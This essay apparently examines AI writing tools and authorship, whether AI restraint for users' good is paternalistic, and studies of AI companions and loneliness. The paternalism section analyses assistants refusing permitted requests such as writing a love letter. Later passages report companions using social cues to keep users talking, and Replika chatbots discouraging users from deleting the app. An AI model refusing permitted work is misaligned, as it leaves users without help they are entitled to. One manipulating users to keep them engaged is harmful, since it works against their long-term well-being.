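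An early experiment found a mismatch between people's sense of ownership and the credit they claim. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to publish four online postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote the other three: one they could edit by up to 30 words, one they picked from three options, and one they had to accept unchanged. Participants mostly felt that the AI postcards belonged to the AI, and being able to edit or choose made no clear difference. Yet for each AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI in the author field. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

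In a second study, 96 people received two finished postcards. The researchers told them that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha the other, although GPT-3 had written both. This time participants chose the author from a menu. For the postcard attributed to the AI, 71 named the AI, and for the one attributed to Sasha, 79 named a human ghostwriter. Whether people named the AI correlated only weakly (0.24) with how much they felt the text was theirs.

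The rise from about a fifth to about three quarters suggests that many people leave out the AI because a blank author field doesn't remind them of it, though the two studies also differed in other ways. Participants also had little at stake, since they hadn't been to New York and nobody received the cards. People who write for a living may leave out the AI more deliberately. In *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025), writers kept their claim to authorship by controlling the revisions, and those who claimed authorship disclosed their use of AI less.

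### "Who Owns the Text?"

In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested an editor they had designed to protect authorship. It used GPT-4o and offered one sentence at a time, only when the writer clicked a button. The sentence appeared in grey and turned black if accepted. Each of the 176 participants wrote three texts of at least 200 words: a business email without AI, a project proposal with plain suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", whom the editor presented as a style and tone coach. Half of the participants also submitted a writing sample. GPT-4o extracted five features of their style from it, such as formality and sentence structure, and imitated them in its suggestions.

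The table shows how the two assisted texts differed from the email. The ownership score is the average of the answers to four questions about ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection.

| | Proposal, plain suggestions | Cover letter, Emma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership (1 to 7) | −1.03 | −0.85 |
| Mental workload (1 to 7) | −0.88 | −0.91 |
| Quality, as raters judged it (1 to 7) | −0.28 | −0.18, possibly chance |
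| Share of the final text from AI | +31 points | +28 points |

People did less work and felt less ownership, while quality stayed about the same or fell slightly. But some of the difference in ownership may come from the task, because everyone wrote the email alone and nobody wrote a proposal or cover letter without AI.

Imitating the writer's style raised ownership by 0.43 points on average. Most of this came from the cover letter, where ownership rose by 0.86 points, with no clear gain in the other two texts. Draxler and colleagues had found no benefit when they trained GPT-3 on people's own writing, but with 15 people in each group they could easily have missed one. All of their participants also provided writing samples and believed that the AI had learned from them, whereas in the newer study only the group with imitated style did. Some of the 0.43-point gain may therefore come from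 contributing a sample rather than from how well the suggestions fitted.

Zhang and colleagues derive five design patterns from the editor, but the experiment tested some of them far better than others.

| Pattern | In the editor | Evidence from the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggest only on request | A button | None, since both assisted tasks had it |
| Keep suggestions short | One sentence | None, for the same reason |
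| Match the writer's voice | Five features from a sample | Random assignment; ownership rose |
| Use a persona to keep the reader in mind, not to write | Emma the coach | Weak, since only the cover letter had it |
| Show what comes from AI when the writer decides | Grey text until she accepts it | None, since both assisted tasks had it |

Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, cite an earlier experiment in which ownership fell more when the AI suggested whole paragraphs than when it suggested sentences. In another, people felt more ownership when they worked suggestions into the text by hand than when the system inserted them. A designer could also limit the AI to commenting on the text. *AnchoredAI* (2025) attaches AI comments to particular passages and reports that this improves writers' agency and ownership.

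The order of work may also matter. *PeerPen* (2026) studied a tool that helps people write supportive replies to others with mental health problems. One participant wrote first, then had the AI strengthen the reply, and called the result a fair collaboration. Another felt they were mainly editing the AI's work and would have preferred to write first. The student could write a clumsy draft of her speech before she asks for help.

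### Interfaces that encourage longer prompts

In an experiment published in July 2025, Joshi and Vogel had people write prompts of fixed lengths, from 3 to 150 words, which an AI turned into short stories. People who wrote longer prompts felt the stories were more their own. A strict minimum would annoy many users, so Joshi and Vogel then tried two interfaces that accept short prompts but make them harder to submit. Both show a gauge that fills as the user types and is full at 150 words. In one, a user with a shorter prompt has to hold down the submit button for up to 60 seconds. In the other, she has to "pump" the gauge full by moving a slider up and down, up to 225 times.

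The first experiment had 29 participants. In the second, 30 new people used the same interfaces, but whenever they stopped typing, an AI suggested what they might add, such as how the characters' relationship affects the story. The table gives medians.

| | Ordinary button | Hold the button | Pump the slider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words in prompt | 15 | 35 | 49 |
| Ownership (0 to 100) | 28 | 41 | 47.5 |
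| Words in prompt, with AI suggestions | 19 | 155 | 150.5 |
| Ownership, with AI suggestions | 39.5 | 59 | 49 |

Both interfaces raised ownership in both experiments. For the first, Joshi and Vogel report an effect size (Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1) of 0.13, though their test statistic gives 0.17. The second experiment's statistic gives 0.24. These effects are small, and participants always used the ordinary button first, so they may also have come to like the task more before they tried the other two.

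When given AI suggestions, people using the new interfaces wrote at least 100 more words than people in the first experiment, but they didn't clearly feel more ownership. Across both experiments, ownership was more closely related to reported mental effort than to word count. One participant felt "a slightly deeper connection" to the story because moving the slider felt like work, even though moving it had no effect on the story.

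### What fiction writers count as theirs

Writers disagree about which contributions make a story theirs. Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?*, interviewed nine professional and nine non-professional writers after each had tried an AI co-writing tool. Non-professionals tended to feel the draft was theirs as long as the AI expanded on their own ideas. Professionals put more weight on style and wording, and one felt unable to claim any ownership because the text was so unlike their own writing. Others in both groups, including one who said "you have to suffer", wanted to have worked for the story.

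A songwriting assistant that preserved only the user's ideas would therefore suit many amateurs but fail many professionals. A single writer can also be satisfied with a system in some respects but not others. In *TombWriter* (2026), all five participants claimed ownership of the fiction they had written with AI, but one said their voice was lost because the characters no longer spoke as they did in the writer's head. Another was reluctant to own text that was obviously written by AI.

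Professional writers can make many choices and still use AI text. The Japanese novelist Rie Kudan, whom Zhang and colleagues mention, won a prestigious literary award and then confirmed that AI had helped write the book. She received the credit and publicly answered for the book, but that doesn't show how many of its choices were hers.

### Raising the feeling without the contribution

Carrera and colleagues gave writers one of three tools that worked identically but looked different. One looked like a chat partner and another used magical imagery. The third had sliders and menus for qualities such as style and creativity, but these controls didn't affect the text. One writer with this tool said that changing the settings gave them more control over their work and made them feel better about it. Others noticed that the settings did nothing. The study's title comes from a participant who recalled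 that manufacturers of 1950s pancake mix told customers to add an egg, which the mix didn't need, so that the pancakes would feel homemade.

Pumping the gauge full is also a small effort, like adding an egg to a cake mix, but it contributes nothing to the story. In Joshi and Vogel's first experiment, 11 of the 29 participants added no words after first touching the slider and pumped to fill the rest of the gauge. The results don't show how much these participants' sense of ownership rose, but if it rose, nothing they had put into the story explains it. Many people would probably distinguish this kind of effort from creating something. *A Paradigm for Creative Ownership* (2025) cites evidence that people ascribe more ownership to creating something than to an equivalent amount of labour.

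Style matching is a harder case. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it made people feel more ownership, but it also raised the AI's share of the text by about five percentage points. They interpret this as people extending their own expression with help. That may be right, since a writer who accepts only sentences she might have written is still exercising judgement. But she may also recognise her own habits in the text and mistake them for decisions she made. Style matching did not change how much people edited, so the editor's logs provide no evidence that it made them do more.

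A designer who rewards a tool for high ownership ratings has made the feeling of ownership a target, and there are easy ways to produce it. A songwriting tool could ask the student to name the song, give her a mood slider that does nothing, and imitate her old lyrics so well that she stops writing new ones. Each feature might raise her rating while she wrote less. These features would supply the feeling without what should give rise to it, like the injection that makes Sisyphus love his stone.

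People can also feel less ownership than their contribution warrants. A songwriter who rejects forty of the assistant's lines and rewrites the rest may feel that the song isn't hers because AI was involved. Showing her what she changed would make her sense of ownership more accurate and therefore stronger. Carrera and colleagues cite a system that increased users' sense of ownership by tracking which text came from the AI.

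### What to measure beside the feeling

Designers could tell these cases apart by comparing the feeling with what the person contributed and what she can do afterwards. For a song, they might use four measures.

| Measure | How to take it | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choices made | Count her decisions that changed the song | A new chorus matters more than a comma |
| Text kept | Find the share of the lyrics she wrote, and the share of AI lines she left unchanged | Ideas she took from the AI and put in her own words |
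| Explanation | A week later, ask why the second verse changes key and what she rejected | Good songwriters can't always explain, and anyone can invent a reason |
| Continuation | Ask her to write another verse without the tool | A skilled writer may do well with a song she hardly shaped |

The first measure has to exclude choices that make no difference, which a designer can find by changing the person's input and running the tool again. If the song comes out much the same wherever the person sets the mood slider, setting it was not a choice about the song. A designer could also ask how different the song would be if somebody else had pressed the button. That would be more informative than the looser test one participant in *TombWriter* proposed, "If not for me, would this exist?", because anyone who presses the button passes it.

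Counting text is easier, and Zhang and colleagues' editor did this, but they warn that their count misses suggestions that people paraphrased or retyped. Counting also gives a dull linking sentence the same weight as a song's most important line.

Tests of explanation and continuation take more time, but they are harder to pass by adding decorative controls. They can also reveal the kind of poor recall that Chen and Gero found with an ordinary chatbot. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) likewise reports higher performance, lower retention and reduced ownership among programming students. A tool that raised those students' sense of ownership but not their retention would still leave them unable to explain their code.

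Designers should also record credit and answerability separately. They could ask the student how she would tell her bandmates the song was made, and whether she has read every line she is about to sing. The postcard studies suggest that her answers may have little to do with her ownership rating.

The tool is probably supporting authorship if choices, explanation and continuation all improve along with the feeling of ownership. If only the feeling improves, the designer has probably just given users a token task, like adding an egg to cake mix. Goodhart's law applies to these measures too, since a system could raise the count of choices by adding trivial ones.

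### People who want the text

Many users would say they want a good letter and don't care about being its author. Joshi and Vogel cite a study in which people felt less ownership when AI acted as the writer, but accepted lower pay in return for its help. An assistant would be a nuisance if it insisted that a student contribute creatively to a complaint to her landlord.

Personal messages are less clear-cut. Users in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* most often described the AI as translating feelings they already had into words. If the flatmate knows why he is sorry but freezes whenever he tries to write it down, a draft that he checks against what he means could be better than silence. The decision that matters here is whether the words are true, and he can make it without having written them. But other users turned to AI to work out what they felt. If the flatmate did that and accepted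 the first answer, Sam would be reading the assistant's guess at the flatmate's feelings.

AI also lets people make things they couldn't make before. A student who plays only guitar can hear her song with strings, and an amateur can try a genre that once seemed out of reach. Draxler and colleagues point out that designers first developed predictive text for people with motor or cognitive impairments, so they wouldn't have to type every letter. A poet who picks each word from a list with her eyes makes all the choices in her poem, but any measure that equated authorship with physical effort would rank her below someone who had pumped a slider 225 times.

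As with effort, the parts that should stay with the user vary from person to person. A tool could ask the user which parts she wants to make herself, offer only comments on those, and produce the rest in full. The student might not know until she hears the strings and wishes she had written them, so the tool should also let her take a part back.

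## Whether restraint for the user's own good is paternalistic

A songwriting tool that asks a student which parts she wants to make herself leaves the decision to her. If it refused to help with lyrics because she ought to write her own, she could reasonably call it paternalistic. Paternalism means overriding or replacing a person's judgement about their life for their own good. Philosophers disagree about the details, which matters here because restraint is mostly a matter of what a system doesn't do.

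### Two definitions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. Someone acts paternalistically towards another person, by doing something or by omitting to do it, if:

1. the act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
2. the other person has not consented to it; and
3. the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare, or in some way promote their interests, values or good.

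The first condition, that the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, is the hardest to apply. Threatening someone with force clearly meets it. But suppose a father thinks his daughter is bad with money, so he leaves her share to a sibling with instructions to use it for her benefit. She had no legal claim to the money, and Dworkin doubts that this counts as interference. The second condition, that the person hasn't consented, also covers people who don't know what is happening to them.

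The philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks paternalism is wrong because it substitutes one person's judgement for another's. By her definition, which Groll (2018) quotes in *Paternalism and Rights*, A treats B paternalistically if A puts her own judgement or agency in place of B's, on a matter that B is entitled to control, because A thinks hers is or may well be better. Omissions can count too. Shiffrin applies the term only to the treatment of competent adults, so a parent who treats a child as a child is not being paternalistic.

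Two of Groll's cases show why the choice of definition matters. Fatima's love of loud concerts is ruining her hearing. In the first case, her friend Rob hides her car keys to stop her going to one. In the second, she would have to take Rob's car, so he hides his own keys. He is entitled to keep his car to himself, yet many people would still call this paternalistic. Groll explains their reaction by saying that competent adults have a right that nobody else act only or mainly for their good without their authorisation. Presents and surprise parties don't normally violate this right because people implicitly authorise them.

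AI companies are usually in Rob's second position, since what they withhold is their own.

### Five cases

Suppose that in each of these cases the student is an adult and the company's only motive is her own good.

| Case | On Dworkin's conditions | On Shiffrin's definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A break reminder that she can dismiss | Not paternalistic, because she is free to carry on | Not paternalistic, because she still decides |
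| A tutor that withholds the answer in a mode she chose | Not paternalistic, because she consented | Not paternalistic, because it follows her own judgement |
| A companion that ends a long session | Paternalistic if cutting her off interferes with her liberty | Paternalistic |
| An assistant that declines to write a love letter | Doubtful, because she can write it herself | Paternalistic if the reason is that she would be better off writing it |
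| A product that never offered the feature | Doubtful, because she loses nothing she had | Paternalistic if its makers thought they knew better than users |

The verdict on the reminder assumes that it appears only occasionally. Cornell's *A Third Theory of Paternalism* compares two husbands whose spouses work too much. One arrives at his spouse's office on a Friday, announces that he has had the day's meetings rescheduled, and takes his spouse sailing despite meek protests. The other never overrules his spouse, but he hides the phone, gets their daughter to call and say she misses her parent, and delays passing on messages from work. Cornell finds the second husband more objectionable, even though he uses less force. By that reasoning, a companion that remarks every evening on how long the student has been at home could be worse than one that closes once, at two in the morning, and tells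 her why.

The tutor avoids paternalism only while the student's choice to use the mode still applies. If she asks for the answer after an hour and the tutor refuses to leave the mode, her earlier consent may no longer cover withholding it. If her university switched the mode on, she may never have consented.

Whether declining to write the love letter is paternalistic depends largely on whose good the company has in mind. The student wants to write to someone she met at the chess club. An assistant might decline because that person would want to know who chose the words. Neither definition would apply then, because the concern is for someone else, though the refusal might still annoy her. If the assistant declined so that she would learn to express her own feelings, it would be replacing her judgement about her own romance.

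A missing feature is the hardest kind of restraint to judge from outside, because whether it is paternalistic can depend on the company's motive. Cornell imagines a host who serves no dessert. Nobody could call him paternalistic if he is saving money, but they could if he thinks his guests are getting fat. The guests can't tell his reason from the missing dessert. Similarly, a company may leave out a button for writing messages in the user's name because it is expensive to build, or because the company thinks people should write to their friends themselves.

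Cornell himself concludes that paternalism is objectionable because of what it implies, not because of its motive. In his view, a paternalistic act implies that one person knows better than another about something within the other's control, and it is wrong when this is insulting. People can imply this by accident, just as they can insult by accident. What an act implies also depends on which justifications are available. If a company doesn't explain why its assistant won't write love letters, the student has to work out the most likely reason, which may be that the company thinks she can't run her own love life.

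### The argument, premise by premise

Someone who objects to restraint could argue as follows:

1. Restraint prevents the user from doing something she has chosen to do, or makes it harder.
2. She has not agreed to it.
3. The company does it because it thinks it knows better than she does what is good for her.
4. Nobody may treat a competent adult this way without a special justification.

If all four premises are true, a company wrongs its users by restraint unless it has such a justification.

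A defender can answer the first premise by saying that nobody has a claim to every possible service. A chess club doesn't restrict its members' liberty by not teaching them the guitar. This reply works less well if the student can't easily go elsewhere, either because one company supplies nearly every assistant or because all the large companies adopt the same rule. If Rob owned the only car in the village, hiding his keys would keep Fatima at home as effectively as a law against concerts. The student could still write her letter by hand, but someone who can't write without an assistant would lose something important because of a rule she had no say in.

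The defender may add that some default is unavoidable. When the student types "help me write to Anna", the assistant has to respond somehow, whether with a finished letter, an outline or a question. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this point about a cafeteria, where customers tend to take the food at eye level, so any arrangement will influence what they eat. They use the word "nudge" for an arrangement that steers people without removing options or changing their incentives much. An assistant that opens with a question, but writes the letter if the student asks again, is nudging her.

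But the need for some default doesn't justify a hidden one. Suppose a companion gave duller replies after eleven at night so that people would lose interest and go to bed. The student couldn't switch this off because she wouldn't know about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a limited test, under which a nudge reduces a person's autonomy if, on learning of it, she would reject it and it would stop working. The duller replies might well fail this test. An opening question would probably pass, since she can see it and say that she just wants the letter.

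The second premise is false for anyone who has bound herself in advance. In one savings scheme, employees agree now to put part of their future pay rises into a pension, which they find easier than giving up current pay. The student could likewise tell her assistant on Monday not to write personal messages for her until Sunday. If it refuses to write one on Thursday, it is carrying out her decision. Accepting long terms and conditions would hardly count as making the same decision, though. There are also limits to how far people can bind themselves. John Stuart Mill argued that nobody should be able to contract into slavery, because doing so gives up the freedom that makes contracts worth respecting. Going a week without scripted messages is far less serious, but it still seems reasonable to let her cancel after a short delay.

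Another reply is that, without restraint, the AI may already be influencing the student's choices. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, use the term "social reward hacking" for an AI system's use of social cues to shape people's preferences in ways that serve its short-term objectives, such as longer conversations, at the expense of their long-term well-being. They cite evidence that chatbots made by the companion company Replika have discouraged users from deleting the app. If a companion has spent the evening persuading the student to stay, her decision to stay is partly a result of that persuasion, and a company that removes the persuasion lets her decide for herself.

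This is a good reason to stop the companion from persuading her to stay, but it doesn't justify pushing her to leave. She can still talk until midnight if the companion stops saying how much it will miss her, but not if it locks her out at ten.

The third premise may also be false because the company is acting in its own interest. It might end long sessions because they are expensive to run or because it fears being sued. Dworkin's third condition requires that the person's good be the only reason, so this would not be paternalism. The student is no better off for that, and if the company tells her it is acting out of care, it also misleads her. Cornell, who doesn't judge paternalism by motive, considers a similar defence of motorcycle helmet laws, that their purpose is to save public money on health care. He thinks such a law is still paternalistic because it still implies that riders will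 choose badly. The defence only adds that their bad choices matter because they affect everyone else.

That leaves the fourth premise, and philosophers who accept some paternalism disagree about how much it allows. Weak paternalists would interfere only when people choose means that are likely to defeat their own ends. Strong paternalists would also interfere with ends they consider mistaken. If the student has said that she wants to get better at expressing herself, a weak paternalist could defend withholding the letter. If she just wants Anna to know how she feels, only a strong paternalist would insist that she ought to value writing the letter herself.

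Strong paternalism faces a special difficulty with personal goods such as friendship, play and a project of one's own. Mill thought that a person's way of laying out his life was best "because it is his own mode", whatever its other merits. The main reason for restraint is that these goods lose something when someone else produces them. If that is right, a company that decides how the student should pursue them also takes over part of what should be hers. It might improve her letters, but it cannot assume that she is better off overall.

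The argument therefore fails against the reminder and the tutor mode the student chose. It is strongest against the companion that ends the session and the assistant that refuses outright. Those two are justified only if the student has agreed to them or there is some special reason to doubt that she is choosing freely.

### Assistants as fiduciaries

People give some professionals, such as lawyers and physicians, considerable authority to act for them, on strict conditions. These professionals are fiduciaries, with a legal duty to act in the best interests of the people who rely on them. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes a similar duty for conversational AI. Ordinary tools have no such duty, but Erickson argues that a system designed to seem attentive and understanding invites people to treat it as an adviser and should have an adviser's responsibilities. In practice,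 the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy the system.

The proposal has three main parts:

- The system would act in good faith for the user's best interest. It could make honest mistakes, but it would not optimise for engagement at the cost of the user's mental well-being.
- It would disclose conflicts of interest. If a platform had taken money from payday lenders, for example, it would have to say so when a user asked about small-business loans. If a conflict were harmful enough, the system might decline to answer and explain why.
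- It would protect what users tell it, and normally pass nothing to third parties without their explicit permission.

A fiduciary duty answers the worry about commercial motives better than the worry about paternalism. A fiduciary companion would have to put the student's interests first and tell her if its maker earned more when she stayed longer. But a loyal adviser can still be paternalistic. Erickson uses physicians as one model, and a physician who hides a diagnosis to spare a patient's feelings is a standard example of paternalism.

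Erickson addresses this problem with the example of a user who asks for tips on the best vape. His fiduciary would warn about the risks but still provide the information, and would refuse only egregious requests, such as illegal or highly unethical ones. To decide when to refuse, he suggests considering how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects other people. By these criteria, the assistant should probably write the love letter, perhaps after suggesting that the student try a first draft. The companion should probably advise her to go to bed, but keep talking if she wants to. Years of lonely evenings could do serious harm, but that harm would build slowly, so the companion would have plenty of time to advise her.

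Someone would also have to decide what is in a user's best interest. Erickson grants that this varies between cultures, and leaves open how to reconcile that variation with universal standards of human rights. He answers doubts about feasibility by arguing that law firms and medical practices meet similar duties. But a lawyer usually advises a client on a particular legal matter. An assistant may advise the same person on her rent, songs and love life in one evening, and a court would find it much harder to decide whether it had served her interests in all of them. The proposal is a short position paper, and Erickson has not tested it on users.

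### Present and future selves

A user's present interests can also conflict with her later ones. Kirk and colleagues list this among the dilemmas of "socioaffective alignment", by which they mean aligning an AI system with human goals while accounting for how the system and its user influence each other. Should the system give the user what she wants now, or challenge her if that would benefit her later? And how should it weigh her later well-being against her present well-being?

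Kirk and colleagues connect the dilemma with competence, the experience of mastering something, which psychologists regard as a basic need. An assistant that always does the task satisfies this need only shallowly, while one that makes the user work may cause discomfort now for the sake of growth later. They mention friction as one way to keep skills from declining. They also allow the system to try to change a person's behaviour with sound arguments and evidence, but only "if this is sought by the user".

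Restraint is much less likely to be paternalistic if the user has asked for it. A student might ask an assistant on Monday to help her write her own messages, then on Thursday ask it to write one for her. Both wishes are hers, so the assistant can reasonably remind her of what she said on Monday. If she had never said it, the company that makes the assistant would be guessing what she will later want and putting that guess ahead of what she is asking for now.

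If a companion sends a user to bed early all winter and she is glad of it in spring, her approval is some evidence that the companion was right, but it isn't independent evidence, because the companion has influenced her. Kirk and colleagues point out that people's preferences change through their relationships with AI systems. She might approve partly because the companion spent the winter persuading her that early nights were good for her. If they had talked until two every night instead, she might have approved of that just as sincerely.

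The future self doesn't always deserve priority either. In November the student is lonely, and a long conversation may be what gets her through the week. Her loneliness matters even though she will have friends by spring. The case for protecting her future self is strongest when a present choice would damage her ability to choose. Some philosophers use this argument to justify keeping people from drugs that destroy the mind. One late night with a companion is far from that kind of damage, but a growing dependence that she has tried and failed to end might come close.

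### When users objected

OpenAI faced protests over both kinds of change, one made mainly to simplify the product and one made for users' own good. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT because it wanted a single system to choose a suitable model for people, instead of giving them a long menu. Many users complained that GPT-4o had been warmer, that they had built their work around it, or that they had lost something like a friend without warning. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. People protested again when OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

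The second kind of change came in September 2025, when users noticed that ChatGPT was sending some emotional or sensitive messages to a different model, even when they had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI said it did this because the other model would respond more carefully to people who might be in distress. Users objected that they were adults, that they had paid for the model they selected, and that nothing in the conversation showed that the model had changed.

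The August withdrawal does not meet Dworkin's third condition, because OpenAI was mainly simplifying its product. The rerouting comes much closer to paternalism. It was done for users' own good, those who complained had not agreed to it, and it replaced a choice they had made. The lack of notice made it worse, because users could not object to a switch they didn't know about.

Kirk and colleagues cite earlier reports, from 2023 and 2024, of users who were heartbroken after companies changed their policies on sexual content, distressed when routine maintenance temporarily separated them from a companion, or grieving after a service closed. Besides the harm to users, they see a risk, because developers need to be able to correct or shut down an AI system, and users' attachment can make this very difficult even if the system doesn't resist.

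Such protests show that some users felt a real loss, but not how many, and people who were relieved had little reason to post. Strong attachment makes a sudden change more harmful, but it may also be what worried the company. A company with that worry would still do better to give users notice and time to adjust than to change the system overnight.

### Tests for restraint

An assistant that holds something back for the user's own good should say what it is holding back and why, at the moment it does so, and the company should include any commercial or legal reasons. Restraint may still work when users know about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2014 study of end-of-life care in which a default had just as much effect when people knew that someone had chosen it for its effectiveness. Deciding when to stop chatting is very different, but the study gives designers some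 reason to try openness first. Disclosure alone is not enough, however. Cornell doubts that signs explaining a cafeteria's layout would satisfy people who object to nudging, because the layout would still imply that they can't choose their own lunch.

The user should also be able to reverse the restraint. In most cases, this means a setting that she can easily find and change without paying more. A companion could suggest stopping at eleven and continue if she says no. An assistant could first ask what she wants to tell Anna, then write the letter if she still wants one. If she asked in advance to be held to her decision, a delay before the change takes effect is reasonable.

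Restraint should serve aims that the user has stated. The company then decides only how to pursue those aims, and it has something close to the authorisation that Groll requires. It has to read the aims narrowly. If the student says that she wants more friends, she has not agreed to lose access to her companion at ten o'clock. People also change their minds, so the assistant should check now and then that they still have the aims they stated. For a new user, who has stated no aims, the company should choose the least restrictive default and ask what she wants.

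Stricter limits are easier to justify for children and for people in crisis. Mill placed the burden of proof on those who would interfere with a competent adult, but for a child he placed it on those who object to the interference. A parent can reasonably set a bedtime that a company could not impose on an adult. A company that sets stricter limits for children has to know which users are children, and adults it mistakes for children need a quick way to correct the error.

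The justification for intervening when people are in crisis is that they may not be choosing freely. In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge and nobody can warn him in a language he understands. Soft paternalists would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger. Some philosophers also argue that everyone would agree in advance to short interventions against suicide, knowing that depression can affect anyone. An assistant that sees signs of suicidal intent can therefore interrupt a role-play and direct the person to urgent help without waiting for permission. It should not treat ordinary sadness or loneliness this way. Many people turn to an AI companion because they are lonely, and if loneliness counted as a crisis, the exception would cover a large share of the adults it was meant to leave alone.

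## Friendship: what studies of AI companions have found

Researchers have found signs that AI companions ease loneliness and signs that they deepen it, which makes it harder for companies to decide how to treat lonely users. Most of these researchers measured loneliness, the unpleasant feeling of having less connection than one wants. Someone can have three good friends and still feel lonely, or have none and feel fine. A companion could therefore make a user less lonely without bringing her any closer to a friendship.

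### After one chat and after several weeks

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people how lonely they felt before and after a single session. Some talked to an AI companion, while others talked to a person, watched videos online or did nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as a person did, and more than the videos. In a second, week-long experiment with a control group, the companion kept reducing loneliness. A third experiment compared the companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a very basic chatbot. Feeling heard seemed to explain more of the drop in loneliness than how competently the chatbot handled the conversation.

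A two-week trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) was less encouraging. Researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another first-year student they didn't know, chat with "Sam", a chatbot designed as a caring friend, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day. All completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, at the start and on day 15. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only the students who texted a peer became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts their improvement at around nine per cent. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting than after writing.

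Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that caring for someone else may be what was missing with the chatbot. The psychologist Nicholas Epley says in Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person. Both ideas fit the definition of friendship as mutual concern, but the trial can't confirm them, because a human partner differs from a chatbot in many other ways, including that the partner might become a friend. Students with a human partner were also the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended.

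The UBC researchers point out that their trial doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier. They also note that university students have plenty of chances to meet people, so a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a slightly longer trial by Guingrich and Graziano. They assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days, and found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Among companion users, those who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a larger effect on their dealings with people. This correlation within one group doesn't show that a more human-seeming chatbot would help. Four weeks after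 the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of three modes and one of three kinds of conversation. The modes were text, a neutral voice and a more expressive, "engaging" voice. Participants talked about personal subjects, such as what they were grateful for, about impersonal ones, such as how history shaped technology, or about anything they liked.

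The table gives regression coefficients. Loneliness is scored from 1 to 4, contact with family, friends and others from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot from 1 to 5. The last row shows only an association, because participants chose how long to talk.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Contact with people | Emotional dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral voice instead of text (randomised) | −0.04 | No clear difference reported | −0.07 |
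| Engaging voice instead of text (randomised) | −0.03 | +0.03, possibly chance | −0.11 |
| Personal instead of open conversation (randomised) | +0.03 | No clear difference reported | −0.06 |
| More time per day (chosen by the user) | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 |

The differences in loneliness between the randomised groups are tiny, and Fang and colleagues adjusted them for daily use, which itself depended on the mode. People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with the text chatbot and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who types for six minutes a day may therefore be keener than someone who talks to the engaging voice for the same time, so comparing people with equal use can bring back the kind of bias that randomisation removes.

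The last row could mean that heavy use makes people lonely, which is why it attracts more attention, but it could equally mean that people talked longer in the weeks when they felt lonelier. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for later events, such as a friend moving away in the second week.

Across all nine groups, people ended the month slightly less lonely and with slightly less contact with others. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Participants used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, and most had never used a companion product. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with one.

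### Warmer and more agreeable chatbots

Two later trials randomised the chatbot's manner. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly an AI seemed to want a relationship with its user. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with joking, claiming feelings and taking a personal interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They assigned each of 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to one version, which the participants talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

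At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Mood after a conversation was also slightly better with the warmer versions at first, but that advantage faded. The effect on attachment did not fade. People with the warmer versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person came to want the AI more while liking it less.

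None of this measurably changed people's social lives. The warmer versions changed a combined score of loneliness and social ties by 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10. That rules out a large effect in either direction, at least over four weeks of short conversations. Everyone in the trial used an AI regularly, so the results can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

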